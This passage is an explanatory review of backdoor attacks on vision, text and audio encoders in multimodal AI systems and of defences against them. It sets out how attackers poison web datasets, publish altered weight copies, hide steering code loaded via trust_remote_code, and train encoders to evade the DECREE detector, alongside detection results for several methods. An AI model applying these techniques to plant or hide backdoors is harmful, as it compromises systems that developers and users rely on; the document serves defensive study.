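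In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets, for $60. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets added checks that an image has not changed since the maintainer listed it. These checks also reject images that a website has only resized or recompressed.

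The buyer of a domain controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. Carlini and Terzis assumed control of both. In a later experiment closer to the buyer's position, described in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned the target, a banana. The table compares this with other ways of poisoning CC3M, for two types of image encoder. ResNet-50 is an older design, and ViT-B/16 is a small relative of the encoder in LLaVA.

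| Poisoned examples | ResNet-50: share of data | ResNet-50: success | ViT-B/16: share of data | ViT-B/16: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch, with new captions | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| patch, with original captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0.07% | 19.0% |
| photo filter as trigger | 0.1% | 78.7% | 0.1% | 41.4% |
| faint picture laid over the image | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.1% | 95.8% |
| one chosen photograph, no trigger | 0.01% | 100% | 0.01% | 100% |

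An attacker who could not change captions needed more images and still did badly against the newer type of encoder, the type most multimodal systems use. They would also have to find enough images with suitable captions on domains that are for sale. The encoders tested were all weak, with about 15% to 17% accuracy on ImageNet, because they learned from only 2.3 million image-caption pairs. The results may not hold for an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

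In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the attacker takes image-text pairs from public websites and replaces the captions with plausible but misleading ones. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence for the maker of an encoder. It assumes the attacker can add image-text pairs to the training data but cannot interfere with the training process.

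#### The birthday cake in a public model

Huang and colleagues also report a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. They were testing a way to find poisoned images, which tend to lie unusually far from their nearest neighbours in the embedding space. When they ranked the images in the unpoisoned CC3M dataset by this measure, they noticed a set of similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These pictures appeared 798 times, or about 0.03% of the dataset, which is a larger share than an attacker needs to plant a backdoor with a patch.

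They then searched for a pattern that would make an encoder match any picture to that caption, first for their own CC3M model and then for a public ResNet-50 encoder from the OpenCLIP project, which was trained on a larger dataset, CC12M. When they added the patterns to ImageNet photographs, the success rate was 92.4% on their own model and 98.9% on the public one.

This is good evidence that repeated material in web data can leave an encoder with an unusually strong association, but weaker evidence of a backdoor. The search started with a picture of a birthday cake covering the whole image and then shrank it. If the final pattern still covers much of a photograph, an encoder that matches the result to a birthday cake is working properly, so the success rate means little without the size of the pattern.

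Huang and colleagues ran a control to show that such a search doesn't succeed with just any target. Patterns for "great white shark" reached only 45.4% and 13.1%. However, those searches started from random values and used the team's own model. A fairer control would start from a shark photograph and run on the public OpenCLIP encoder. The 798 copies also come from CC3M, whereas the public model was trained on CC12M.

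#### What poisoning could do to a multimodal system

These experiments measured how an encoder labels pictures by matching them to captions. Poisoning may work less well in a multimodal system, because its builder trains new parts on the encoder's embeddings. Carlini and Terzis noticed that a patch could fool caption matching without fooling a new classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings.

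Poisoning also gives the attacker little control over what the system would describe. In Carlini and Terzis's test, the trigger patch made pictures' embeddings more alike, with an average similarity of 0.78 between pictures with the patch, compared with about 0.1 between ordinary pictures. But in Liu and Zhang's tests on CLIP, poisoning raised the similarity between triggered pictures and one chosen picture by at most about 0.03. They say this is because captions omit most of a picture's detail and the attacker cannot predict which embedding the trigger will produce. A poisoned encoder might lead a system to mention a banana that isn't there, but these results give no reason to expect a detailed description of a scene the attacker chose.

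The maker of an encoder can search its training data for poisoned examples. When Huang and colleagues removed the most isolated 10% of images and retrained the model, the patch attack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 100% to zero, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Scoring all of CC3M took 15 minutes on four GPUs.

Developers can seldom do the same, because they don't have the data. OpenAI writes in its *Model Card* for CLIP that it will not release the dataset, much of which came from crawling the internet. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, the share of downloads that were of models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

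### Altered copies of the weights

BadVision showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a public encoder within hours, without help from its maker. Getting developers to use the altered copy is harder. Liu and Zhang point out that the attacker could also publish a complete multimodal system that contains the altered encoder. A robotics company that downloads the system would receive the encoder without having chosen it.

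The developer sees a model that loads normally and scores almost as well as the original. The description on its web page may not reveal the problem either. The page for OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14-336*, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, describes it as "trained from scratch on an unknown dataset" and has "More information needed" under most headings, so an attacker could easily write a more reassuring one.

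#### How many copies there are

Developers are used to finding the same model under several names. According to *ZipLLM* (2025), about 1.18 million of the 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates of others. Around a third of repositories (the folders in which people publish models) contained at least one duplicate, often because someone had re-uploaded a model unchanged. An exact duplicate is as safe as its original, but a developer cannot tell from the name alone whether a copy is exact.

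Conversions are harder to judge because they are supposed to differ from the original. A converter rewrites the weights for other software and often stores each number in fewer bits to save space. For example, Systran's *Whisper small.en model for CTranslate2* stores OpenAI's speech recogniser at 16-bit precision. The converted file cannot match OpenAI's byte for byte, so a simple comparison can't show whether someone has tampered with it. Systran publishes the command it used, so others can repeat the conversion.

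A developer may also download a copy of a copy. aTrain-core's *faster-whisper-large-v3* duplicates a Systran conversion of Whisper, so anyone who downloads it relies on two publishers besides OpenAI. Another company hosts a mirror of CLIP, *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, which it presents as unchanged, and its download tool checks the file against a known fingerprint. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with these copies, but an attacker's copy would look just as ordinary.

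#### How often people download them

Most downloads of a well-known encoder seem to go to the original. The 336-pixel CLIP had 5.3 million downloads in a month in early 2025, when Hugging Face listed 20 fine-tuned versions and two compressed ones. A version of CLIP that takes smaller images had 6.4 million in a month in the summer of 2026. By comparison, Systran's small Whisper conversion had about 156,000, and Xenova's conversion of CLIP for web browsers, *clip-vit-large-patch14*, had 8,950.

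Longpre and colleagues found that a converted copy of a small CLIP encoder was among the ten most downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 0.8% of downloads. In the same period, three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads. These organisations work mostly on language models and image generators, but their share of downloads shows that many users accept a repackaged model from someone other than its maker.

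Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face listed 28.8 million monthly downloads for one CLIP encoder in the spring of 2026 and 6.4 million that summer, a drop that changes in real use don't easily explain. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that bots and automated software tests inflate the figures, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on thousands of machines is counted only once. Longpre and colleagues reduce the inflation by counting at most one download per user per day.

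#### Copies that outlast the original

Copies of an altered encoder may remain even if a hub discovers and deletes the original. The best measurements of this kind of copying come from language models whose publishers openly removed their safety training. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Three accounts had published 52% of the copies. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public and uses a partly automated process to convert models.

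A service like that could spread a backdoored encoder without knowing it. Compression might weaken the backdoor, but the one in BadVision survived a round of fine-tuning, so small rounding errors may well not disable it. The figures for language models cannot show how fast an altered encoder would spread, because people want models without safety training and tell others about them. An attacker with a backdoored encoder has to attract users with something else, such as higher speed or a convenient format.

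Developers can also receive the wrong weights by accident and not notice. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a mix-up in Pythia-2.8B, a language model used to study training. Widely copied files labelled as the standard version contained the weights of another version, trained on data without duplicates. The files had a plausible size and loaded without errors. The researchers found the problem only because they calculated a fingerprint of every file and saw that some fingerprints matched when they should have differed.

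### Code that comes with the model

The code in a model artifact defines which calculations the computer performs and in what order. An attacker can therefore add a step to the calculation without changing any of the original weights.

In July 2026, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, demonstrated such a backdoor. At one layer of the model, their code replaces the internal vectors h with

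h′ = h + s · T(x)

where T(x) is 1 if the user's text contains the trigger word and 0 if it doesn't, and s is a fixed vector. To find s, the attacker compares the model's average internal vectors for two sets of prompts, such as requests that it refuses and requests that it answers. The difference between the averages is roughly the direction from answering to refusing. Adding it makes the model behave as if it had received a request it should refuse.

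Without the trigger, T(x) is zero and the model calculates exactly what it did before, so clean performance stays the same, whereas BadVision loses a little accuracy. The attacker also doesn't have to train anything.

#### What the added vector did

Briglia and colleagues tested the backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, using the word "image" as the trigger. On more than 26,000 questions about pictures, it made Qwen3-VL refuse every time and LLaVA-1.5 refuse 98.7% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the question set. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase. With other vectors, the systems always classified harmful pictures as harmless and nearly always identified other makes of car as BMWs.

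These rates understate how much the choice of trigger matters in practice. People often type "image" when they ask about a picture, so a developer would soon notice that the system refuses ordinary questions. A rare trigger would stay hidden for longer, but the attacker would have to get it into the user's text. In another test, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as the Latin "o".

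In that test, the researchers changed the text encoders of image generators. The share of pictures that a separate model judged to be violent rose from almost zero to between 27% and 100%, depending on the generator and the prompts. In an image-search system, the attack more clearly reduced accuracy. When the researchers steered results towards pictures of women, the share of first results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches with the correct first result fell from 34.8% to 11.7%.

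#### What carries over to image and audio encoders

Briglia and colleagues changed language models and text encoders, and all their triggers were words. An image encoder like LLaVA's never receives the user's question, so code inside it would have to recognise a visual pattern instead of a word. That is less reliable, because a word reaches the model as an exact number that the code can match, whereas resizing or compressing a picture changes its pixel values. Background noise and recording quality would cause the same problem for a sound trigger.

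An image or audio encoder can also come with its own code, so malicious code could reach a developer the same way. That code could likewise add a vector that shifts the embedding whenever the trigger appears. Fine-tuning on clean data would not remove this step, because it has no trainable weights.

A compromised encoder's effect on the finished system is harder to predict. Briglia and colleagues calculated each vector for a model whose later layers already existed, but a developer who downloads an encoder usually trains a new connector. An unfamiliar shift in the embedding might have no effect on that connector's output, as was apparently the case in Fortier and colleagues' speech experiment. A vector that moved the embedding close to that of a real picture would be more likely to keep working, but one fixed vector cannot do this for every image because each image has a different embedding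 to begin with.

#### What the developer sees

Briglia and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the code. The attacker can put it in a model's repository, where Hugging Face's software can run it if the developer turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Many legitimate models need this setting, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, so a request to turn it on is not a warning sign. The attacker can also offer the code as a package, such as a supposedly faster version of a popular model, which another project may install automatically as a dependency.

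In both cases the model loads and answers normally. In a small test, most practitioners who reviewed the altered code missed the backdoor. The researchers kept their copy in a private repository, so they did not test whether developers would choose it over the original.

### Look-alike names, hijacked packages and unsafe files

An attacker may find it easier to interfere with downloading and installation than with the encoder itself. One method is to publish a malicious package whose name differs from a popular one by a letter or two, so that developers who mistype the popular name install the wrong package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) cites a catalogue of thousands of such attacks on PyPI and npm, the main public collections of Python and JavaScript packages. It also describes a newer variant that exploits AI coding assistants, which sometimes recommend packages that don't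 exist. An attacker can register one of the invented names and wait for developers to follow the recommendation.

Another method needs no mistake by the developer. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that if a company uses a private package and an attacker publishes a public one with the same name, installation software may fetch the attacker's package without warning. A company that keeps its image-processing code in a private package could receive an attacker's version this way, even if its encoder came from the correct source.

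An attacker may also be able to take over a name that existing software still uses. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals have bought expired domains to take over their email addresses, and to serve malware through JavaScript libraries that other websites still loaded. Model repositories could have a similar weakness. The second-largest publisher of compressed copies in the 10a Labs study, with 936 models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. If a hub allowed someone else to register a deleted account's name, programs that still referred to it could fetch the new owner's files.

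Some weight files are also a risk because they use pickle, a Python format that can contain commands as well as numbers. The computer may run those commands as it opens the file, so an attacker doesn't need to understand the encoder or keep it working well. Formats that store only numbers remove this danger, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

The most serious case is an attacker taking over a trusted package, because a developer who installs the correct package from its official source is still exposed. Briglia and colleagues cite the recent compromise of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface, as evidence that attackers target trusted AI software. LiteLLM is not an encoder, and the incident does not show that anyone has altered an encoder's embeddings.

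An attacker could use malicious software on a developer's computer to steal the passwords or keys used to publish models, then replace a well-known encoder with an altered version under the same name. Anyone whose software automatically fetches the latest version would receive the altered one, without the attacker having to persuade them to choose an unfamiliar copy.

### Whether backdoored encoders are in circulation

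None of the research described so far reports a deliberately backdoored image or audio encoder in public circulation. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. According to Help Net Security, BadBone has no known use in deployed systems. The closest case is the OpenCLIP model with the birthday cake, which appears accidental and may not be a true backdoor.

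This is only weak evidence that no such encoder exists. Most of these studies built their own backdoored models rather than searching for existing ones. Huang and colleagues tested one public encoder, and only for a pattern they had already found in related training data. A developer is also unlikely to trigger a well-designed backdoor by chance.

Attacks using backdoored encoders may be rare because they take longer and require more steps than some alternatives. A malicious package can steal passwords as soon as a developer installs it. An attacker who backdoors an encoder has to wait for a company to adopt it, keep it through further training and release a product, and then has to get an image or recording containing the trigger into that product. Someone who only wants to disrupt a system can often do so with a perturbation calculated on the genuine encoder. A backdoor is more attractive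 to a patient attacker with a particular target, who would have good reason to use the trigger sparingly.

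## Detecting a backdoored encoder before and during use

A developer can check an encoder for a backdoor before building on it, by examining its weights, training data or code, and during use, by checking each image or recording as it arrives. In experiments, both kinds of check have caught backdoors that ordinary testing would miss. They also raise false alarms, and researchers have tested most detection methods only against attackers who did not try to evade them.

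### Why ordinary tests fail

Benchmarks miss backdoors because their images don't contain the trigger, and a careful attacker preserves the encoder's performance on clean images. Liu and Zhang ran 2,000 clean photographs through LLaVA-1.5 with BadVision's backdoored encoder, and none activated the backdoor.

Trying random patterns would not help either, so a tester needs some way to guide the search. BadVision's trigger can raise or lower each of the 338,688 colour values in a 336-by-336 image by up to eight steps, so the number of possible triggers has more than 400,000 digits.

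Trigger inversion is a search for an input pattern that makes a suspect model behave as if backdoored. Detectors built for classifiers use the list of classes to guide this search. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier put any image in that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably an attacker's target.

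An encoder has no classes for a tester to check one by one. BadVision's target is a single image chosen by the attacker, and a tester cannot try every possible image. Liu and Zhang add that detectors that compare an image's embedding with what is normal for its class also fail, because the encoder has no classes. A developer could train a small classifier on the encoder's embeddings and test that instead, but the test would make sense only if the attacker's target belonged to one of the classifier's classes. Even then it might not work, since Jia and colleagues found Neural Cleanse insufficient against BadEncoder, which does target a class.

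### Searching for a pattern that makes embeddings alike

DECREE, a detector that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no classes. It exploits the side effect that BadVision's decoy training is designed to hide: a small pattern, even one unrelated to the trigger, can make a backdoored encoder's embeddings of many different pictures alike. In a clean encoder, a pattern has to change the pictures much more to have that effect. In simplified form, DECREE solves

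minimise over t: the size of t, while keeping the average of cos( f(xᵢ ⊕ t), f(xⱼ ⊕ t) ) over pairs of images close to 1

where xᵢ ⊕ t is the image xᵢ with the pattern t applied. DECREE then divides the size of t by the largest size a pattern could have. It flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

Liu and Zhang ran DECREE on several versions of their own attack and on BadEncoder.

| Encoder | DECREE score | Flagged? |
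|---|---|---|
| CLIP, clean | 0.223 | no |
| CLIP, BadEncoder | below 0.1 | yes |
| CLIP, BadVision without decoy training | 0.051 | yes |
| CLIP, BadVision with random decoys | 0.093 | yes |
| CLIP, complete BadVision | 0.220 | no |
| CLIP, untargeted BadVision | 0.157 | no |
| EVA, BadEncoder | below 0.1 | yes |
| EVA, complete BadVision | 0.498 | no |

The signal disappeared because BadVision had used decoys to train the encoder to respond normally to the kind of pattern DECREE finds. Random decoys did not evade detection, which suggests the attacker has to imitate the detector's search quite closely.

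The real trigger still works. It changes each colour value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, so a search that found it would probably have given a score well below 0.1. DECREE failed because its search did not find this trigger, and a search with a different objective might still succeed.

Changing the threshold would not separate 0.220 from 0.223. The untargeted backdoor's score of 0.157 does stand out from the clean CLIP encoder's, but a developer would notice this only if they knew the clean score for that type of encoder. Clean scores vary a lot between types, and Liu and Zhang describe 0.498 as close to normal for EVA.

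Evading DECREE made the attack somewhat harder. Liu and Zhang could bring triggered embeddings close to the target while keeping the DECREE score above 0.1 when they fine-tuned on 5,000 images, but not when they used between 500 and 3,000. The need for more images is not much of an obstacle, since photographs are easy to obtain.

### Scanning a text encoder

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes AMDET, a detector that also scans a whole model without knowing the trigger, the target or the training data. It works on text encoders, such as CLIP's. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, so a clean AMDET result does not show that the part of CLIP inside LLaVA is free of backdoors. AMDET is relevant to image generators and image-search systems, which do use text encoders. Its tests are unusually large.

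A text encoder produces one vector for each word or piece of a word. Wang and colleagues found that when a prompt contains a trigger, all of these vectors become alike, with an average similarity of around 0.8. Each vector normally depends mainly on the marker that opens the prompt, but in a backdoored encoder it depends mainly on the trigger, which leaves the other words with little influence.

AMDET looks for an input that causes this effect. Because words are separate units, a search cannot move gradually from one to another as it can with pixel values. AMDET therefore searches for a vector v, which need not correspond to any real word, and inserts it at the start of each prompt p. It solves

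minimise over v: −A(p, v) + λ · cos( f(p), f(p + v) ) + γ · cos( f(p + v), f_anchor(p + v) )

averaged over a few thousand prompts. A measures how alike the vectors within a prompt become, so the first part favours a v that makes them all similar. The second part favours a v that moves the prompt away from its original meaning. The third compares the suspect encoder with an anchor, an earlier version that the defender assumes is clean, and favours a v to which the two respond differently.

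#### Backdoor-like behaviour in the official CLIP

The search also found such a vector in OpenAI's CLIP, which nobody is known to have tampered with. When Wang and colleagues gave the vector to an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder, the generator produced nearly the same image regardless of the rest of the prompt. The vector appears to be a by-product of ordinary training, as does the birthday-cake pattern in the OpenCLIP model. Wang and colleagues compare the vector to a universal adversarial perturbation.

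To avoid flagging every CLIP model, AMDET checks how the objective changes when v changes slightly. In backdoored encoders, the objective usually rises smoothly in every direction, perhaps because the attacker's training deliberately shaped that region. In clean encoders, its surface is irregular. AMDET raises an alarm only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements are positive, meaning that the surface curves upward.

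#### Results

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 that they had fine-tuned on clean data. On average, it detected 88.9% of the backdoored encoders, and 91.9% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. A scan took about five and a half minutes on a gaming graphics processor. The paper does not list false-alarm rates, but they can be calculated from its other figures because each test used equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

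| Type of text encoder | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | about 13% |
| LongCLIP, a version for longer texts | 95–98% | about 13% |
| SigLIP | 79–80% | 0% |

These rates may be optimistic for CLIP. In further tests on CLIP, apparently with the same settings, AMDET caught 97.3% of the backdoored encoders, but only 75.7% of the encoders it flagged were backdoored. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

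AMDET detected nothing when Wang and colleagues removed the anchor from its objective. A developer who has a trusted original may still need the scan, because fine-tuned and converted copies are supposed to differ from the original.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how AMDET works and penalizes the encoder during training when a triggered prompt's vectors become too alike. AMDET still caught 96% to 97% of these encoders, and the backdoors still worked at least 97.5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the test is milder than the one DECREE failed. BadVision's attacker trains against the patterns that a detector's search would find, whereas this attacker only tried to make the vectors less alike in prompts containing the real trigger. An attacker closer to BadVision's would train the encoder to behave normally on the vectors that AMDET finds, or try to make the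 surface around them irregular.

The same idea might work for images. The BackdoorIDS study describes how a trigger in a picture can also take over an image encoder's attention. However, AMDET's tests did not include image or audio encoders, and they covered only backdoors with a fixed trigger that works in any text.

### Filtering the training data

A common way to search training data for poisoned examples is to compute an embedding for each one, group similar embeddings, and look for a group that doesn't belong. Fortier and colleagues tried this with the recordings from their speech study, some of which contained the typewriter click. Sorting the recordings into four groups separated the poisoned ones from the clean ones, but sorting them into two, the obvious choice with one group for each kind, did not.

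This is probably because recordings differ in other ways, such as the speaker's voice, which can affect the encoder's output more than a click does. With only two groups, the method may divide the recordings by one of those differences. Fortier and colleagues could tell that four was a good number of groups because they knew which recordings they had poisoned. A defender wouldn't know that, and would also have to work out which of the four groups to discard.

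With the nearest-neighbour filter that Huang, Erfani and colleagues used on captioned images, a defender doesn't have to choose a number of groups but still has to decide how many of the most isolated images to remove.

### Reading the code

An architectural backdoor sits in the code that comes with a model and leaves the weights' ordinary behaviour intact, so a scan of the weights may miss it. Reading the code seems the natural check, and Briglia and colleagues tested how well it works with 14 machine-learning practitioners (ten doctoral students, three people from industry and one master's student).

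Each participant received four files, a clean and a backdoored version of the code for Qwen3-VL and for BLIP, an image-and-text model. The backdoor took up 1% to 1.5% of a file. The researchers had written its trigger check as arithmetic that resembled the surrounding calculations, because an explicit check for a particular word would have stood out. The first task did not mention backdoors and gave participants 15 minutes to say which version of each model they preferred and why. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP. They gave reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features, and none of the 14 raised a security concern.

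The researchers then told the participants that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several marked harmless code as suspicious.

Unlike real reviewers, participants didn't have to find the right file among hundreds, but they had only five minutes to read unfamiliar code. None of them is described as a security auditor, and Briglia and colleagues say that the group is too small for broad statistical conclusions. The study shows that a quick reading by competent users is a poor safeguard, but it leaves open how a specialist would do with a day and a clean version for comparison.

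#### Watching the calculation

Briglia and colleagues also propose an automated audit. They present it as a way to inspect the logic that comes with a model, but the detector they tested doesn't scan the code. It watches the model's internal vectors while the model runs. When the backdoor adds its vector at one layer, the change from that layer to the next becomes unusually abrupt. For each input x, the detector records

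ψ(x) = [ cos(h₀, h₁), cos(h₁, h₂), …, cos(h_L−1, h_L) ]

where h₀ to h_L are the model's internal vectors from the first layer to the last. It learns the usual range of these similarities from clean inputs, then flags inputs that fall outside it. The defender needs clean examples but no clean copy of the model, because the backdoor is inactive on inputs without the trigger.

On BLIP, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%) and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. The detector for Qwen3-VL used 108 measurements per input instead of 12, which may partly explain why it did better.

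An alarm can also reveal the trigger. In 499 of the 500 Qwen3-VL cases, the word that contributed most to the alarm was the trigger. Deleting that word cleared the alarm in 491 cases. A developer who sees the same word behind many alarms has good reason to examine the model.

All these triggers were words, and the backdoors were in language models and text encoders. The same measurements could be taken across the layers of an image encoder, but nobody appears to have tested this. The measurements might not reveal BadVision, because its training spreads the backdoor through the encoder's weights instead of inserting a step at one layer.

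### Checking each image during use

A check during use has an advantage over a scan before use because the trigger is in the input when an attacker uses the backdoor. The defender only has to notice that something is wrong with that image, without guessing what the trigger looks like.

#### Hiding an image piece by piece

BackdoorIDS, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, gradually hides an image and measures how its embedding changes. It divides the image into 256 squares and covers them one after another in random order until three quarters are covered. The encoder processes every version.

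As more of a clean image is covered, its embedding changes steadily. The embedding of a triggered image hardly changes at first, because it depends on the trigger rather than the rest of the image. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding changes abruptly to reflect what remains of the real picture. BackdoorIDS groups the embeddings by similarity and flags the image if they form more than one group. The distance threshold for grouping is the average distance among the first five embeddings, multiplied by a fixed factor.

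The method needs no clean data and no training. Huang and colleagues tested it on backdoors in several types of encoder, with triggers in 5% of the images. The backdoors included BadEncoder, BadVision, BadCLIP (a backdoor for CLIP) and Drupe, which is meant to make triggered embeddings blend in with ordinary ones.

| Backdoor | Encoder | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
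| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% |

Two earlier input checks did far worse than BackdoorIDS against BadVision. PatchProcessing caught 41% of triggered images and DeDe caught 7%, with slightly more false alarms. Drupe succeeded less often than the number of triggered images BackdoorIDS missed suggests. About half of those images failed to activate the backdoor, so the attack succeeded in only 7.6% of all cases.

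False alarms are the main problem with BackdoorIDS. In the BadVision test, it caught 97 of the 100 images with the trigger but also flagged about 450 of the 1,900 clean images, so fewer than one in five alarms were correct. If the system refuses every flagged image, ordinary users lose almost a quarter of their answers. With those refusals counted as failures, LLaVA's caption score on clean images fell from 85.3 to 68.7.

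A developer can trade some detection for fewer false alarms. On one BadCLIP encoder, covering the image in 64 larger squares instead of 256 reduced the false alarm rate from 25.8% to 6.7% and the share of triggered images caught from 95.8% to 86.4%. Huang and colleagues don't report results with this setting for BadVision.

The check added 3.2 seconds per image to the 9.9 seconds LLaVA needed to answer, increasing the time by about a third. On one BadCLIP encoder, it also stopped recognising the backdoor when images were heavily compressed, with JPEG quality below 40 out of 100. The study did not test an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker might train the encoder so that the trigger's effect fades gradually as squares disappear, instead of ending abruptly.

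#### Asking other encoders

A developer can also compare the suspect encoder with trusted reference encoders that other people trained independently. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases this approach on the finding that large encoders trained in different ways come to represent the same pictures as similar. If the suspect encoder places a photograph of a bus near portraits while two reference encoders place it near other buses, someone may have tampered with the suspect encoder.

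The embeddings cannot be compared directly, because each encoder has its own vector space, often with a different number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore train a small network on clean images to translate the embeddings into a common form. It then computes

−E = α · (average over references k of cos(s, r_k)) + β

where s is the translated embedding from the suspect encoder, r_k is the one from reference k, and α and β are numbers learned in training. E is low when the encoders agree. The network learns this by comparing embeddings of the same image with embeddings that the researchers deliberately mismatched by taking them from different images.

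The paper also proves a limit on how well this can work. For an ideal version of E,

average E for mismatched images − average E for matched images ≥ I(S; R)

where I(S; R) is the mutual information between the suspect's embeddings and the references', a measure of how much one tells about the other. The more the encoders have in common on clean images, the easier it is to notice a mismatch. The proof is about random mismatches. BadVision should produce something similar, since it pairs the embedding of the target picture with a real photograph of something else. If the attacker chose a target that resembled the real photograph, the gap would be smaller.

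A second version of the defence repairs the embedding instead of raising an alarm. It moves the suspect encoder's embedding in small steps towards one that fits the references. Chen and colleagues tested this on seven backdoors in DINO, an image encoder trained without text, using SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 as references. The average attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 3.4%. A classifier's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 66.5% on triggered images and stayed at about 77% on clean ones. For two backdoors in CLIP, the attack success rate fell to zero.

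The defence also helped against adversarial perturbations on a clean encoder, but less. In these untargeted attacks, 36.3% still succeeded.

During use, the method runs every image through each reference encoder. Repair adds many passes through the small network, and the most accurate setting in one comparison needed 36. The study reports the number of passes but not the processing time, so it is hard to compare the method's computing demands with those of BackdoorIDS.

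The method has two gaps for anyone building a multimodal system. It was not tested against BadVision, and it handles one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA's language model receives 576. A developer could still use the summary vector to flag a possible attack, but repairing all 576 vectors would need a new version of the method. Chen and colleagues leave audio to future work.

A developer with two trusted encoders might do better to build on one of them than to compare a suspect encoder against them. The comparison makes most sense when the suspect encoder can do something the trusted ones can't, or when replacing it would mean retraining a finished system.

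#### When the references share the flaw

The defence assumes that at least some references are sound. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker also controls references, using DINOv2, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec as the reference encoders.

| Compromised references | Success rate | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 62.5% |
| one of four | 0–25.7% | 32.4–59.9% |
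| two of four | 0–78.2% | 4.1–52.8% |
| three of four | 3.9–96.0% | 0.3–34.3% |
| all four | 100% | 0% |

The ranges are wide because the attack's success depended largely on whether SigLIP 2 was among the compromised references. The attack succeeded at least 25.7% of the time when SigLIP 2 was compromised and at most 3.9% of the time when it was not, even if the other three were. The repair network apparently relied mostly on SigLIP 2, so having four references gave much less protection than one might expect.

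Many encoders are trained on overlapping collections of web images, so an attacker could compromise both the suspect encoder and one or more references with a single set of poisoned images. Two fine-tuned copies of the same CLIP model could also inherit the same backdoor. A reference is safer if its maker, training data and training method differ from the suspect's. For example, DINOv2 was trained without captions, so it is a more independent check on CLIP than another encoder trained on web captions.

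#### Watching the language model's attention

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* presents CleanSight, a defence for systems poisoned during fine-tuning. In these systems, the parts of an image that contain the trigger draw attention away from the user's text. CleanSight compares how strongly certain layers of the language model attend to the image and to the text, flags inputs with an unusual balance, and removes the image vectors that attract the most attention. It requires no retraining.

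CleanSight would probably be less useful against BadVision. BadVision's triggered embeddings resemble those of a natural image, so there is no obvious reason they would produce an unusual attention pattern in the language model.

### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

These detectors look for traces that particular attacks leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attacker could avoid leaving any. It proves two main results about classifiers, both under cryptographic assumptions.

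One result shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can run a model but cannot look inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor activates when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, which the attacker can add to any input with a small change. If nobody can forge signatures, no tester with realistic computing power can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers, so even a very large benchmark would miss the backdoor. This assumption is mild, since much of internet security already depends on it. However, someone who examined the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

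The other result concerns testers who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to simpler models, in which the first layer is random numbers and only the last layer is trained. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look just as random but contain a secret pattern. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that the proof assumes is infeasible and that is related to those behind lattice cryptography. The paper proves a similar result for a network with one hidden layer under a different assumption.

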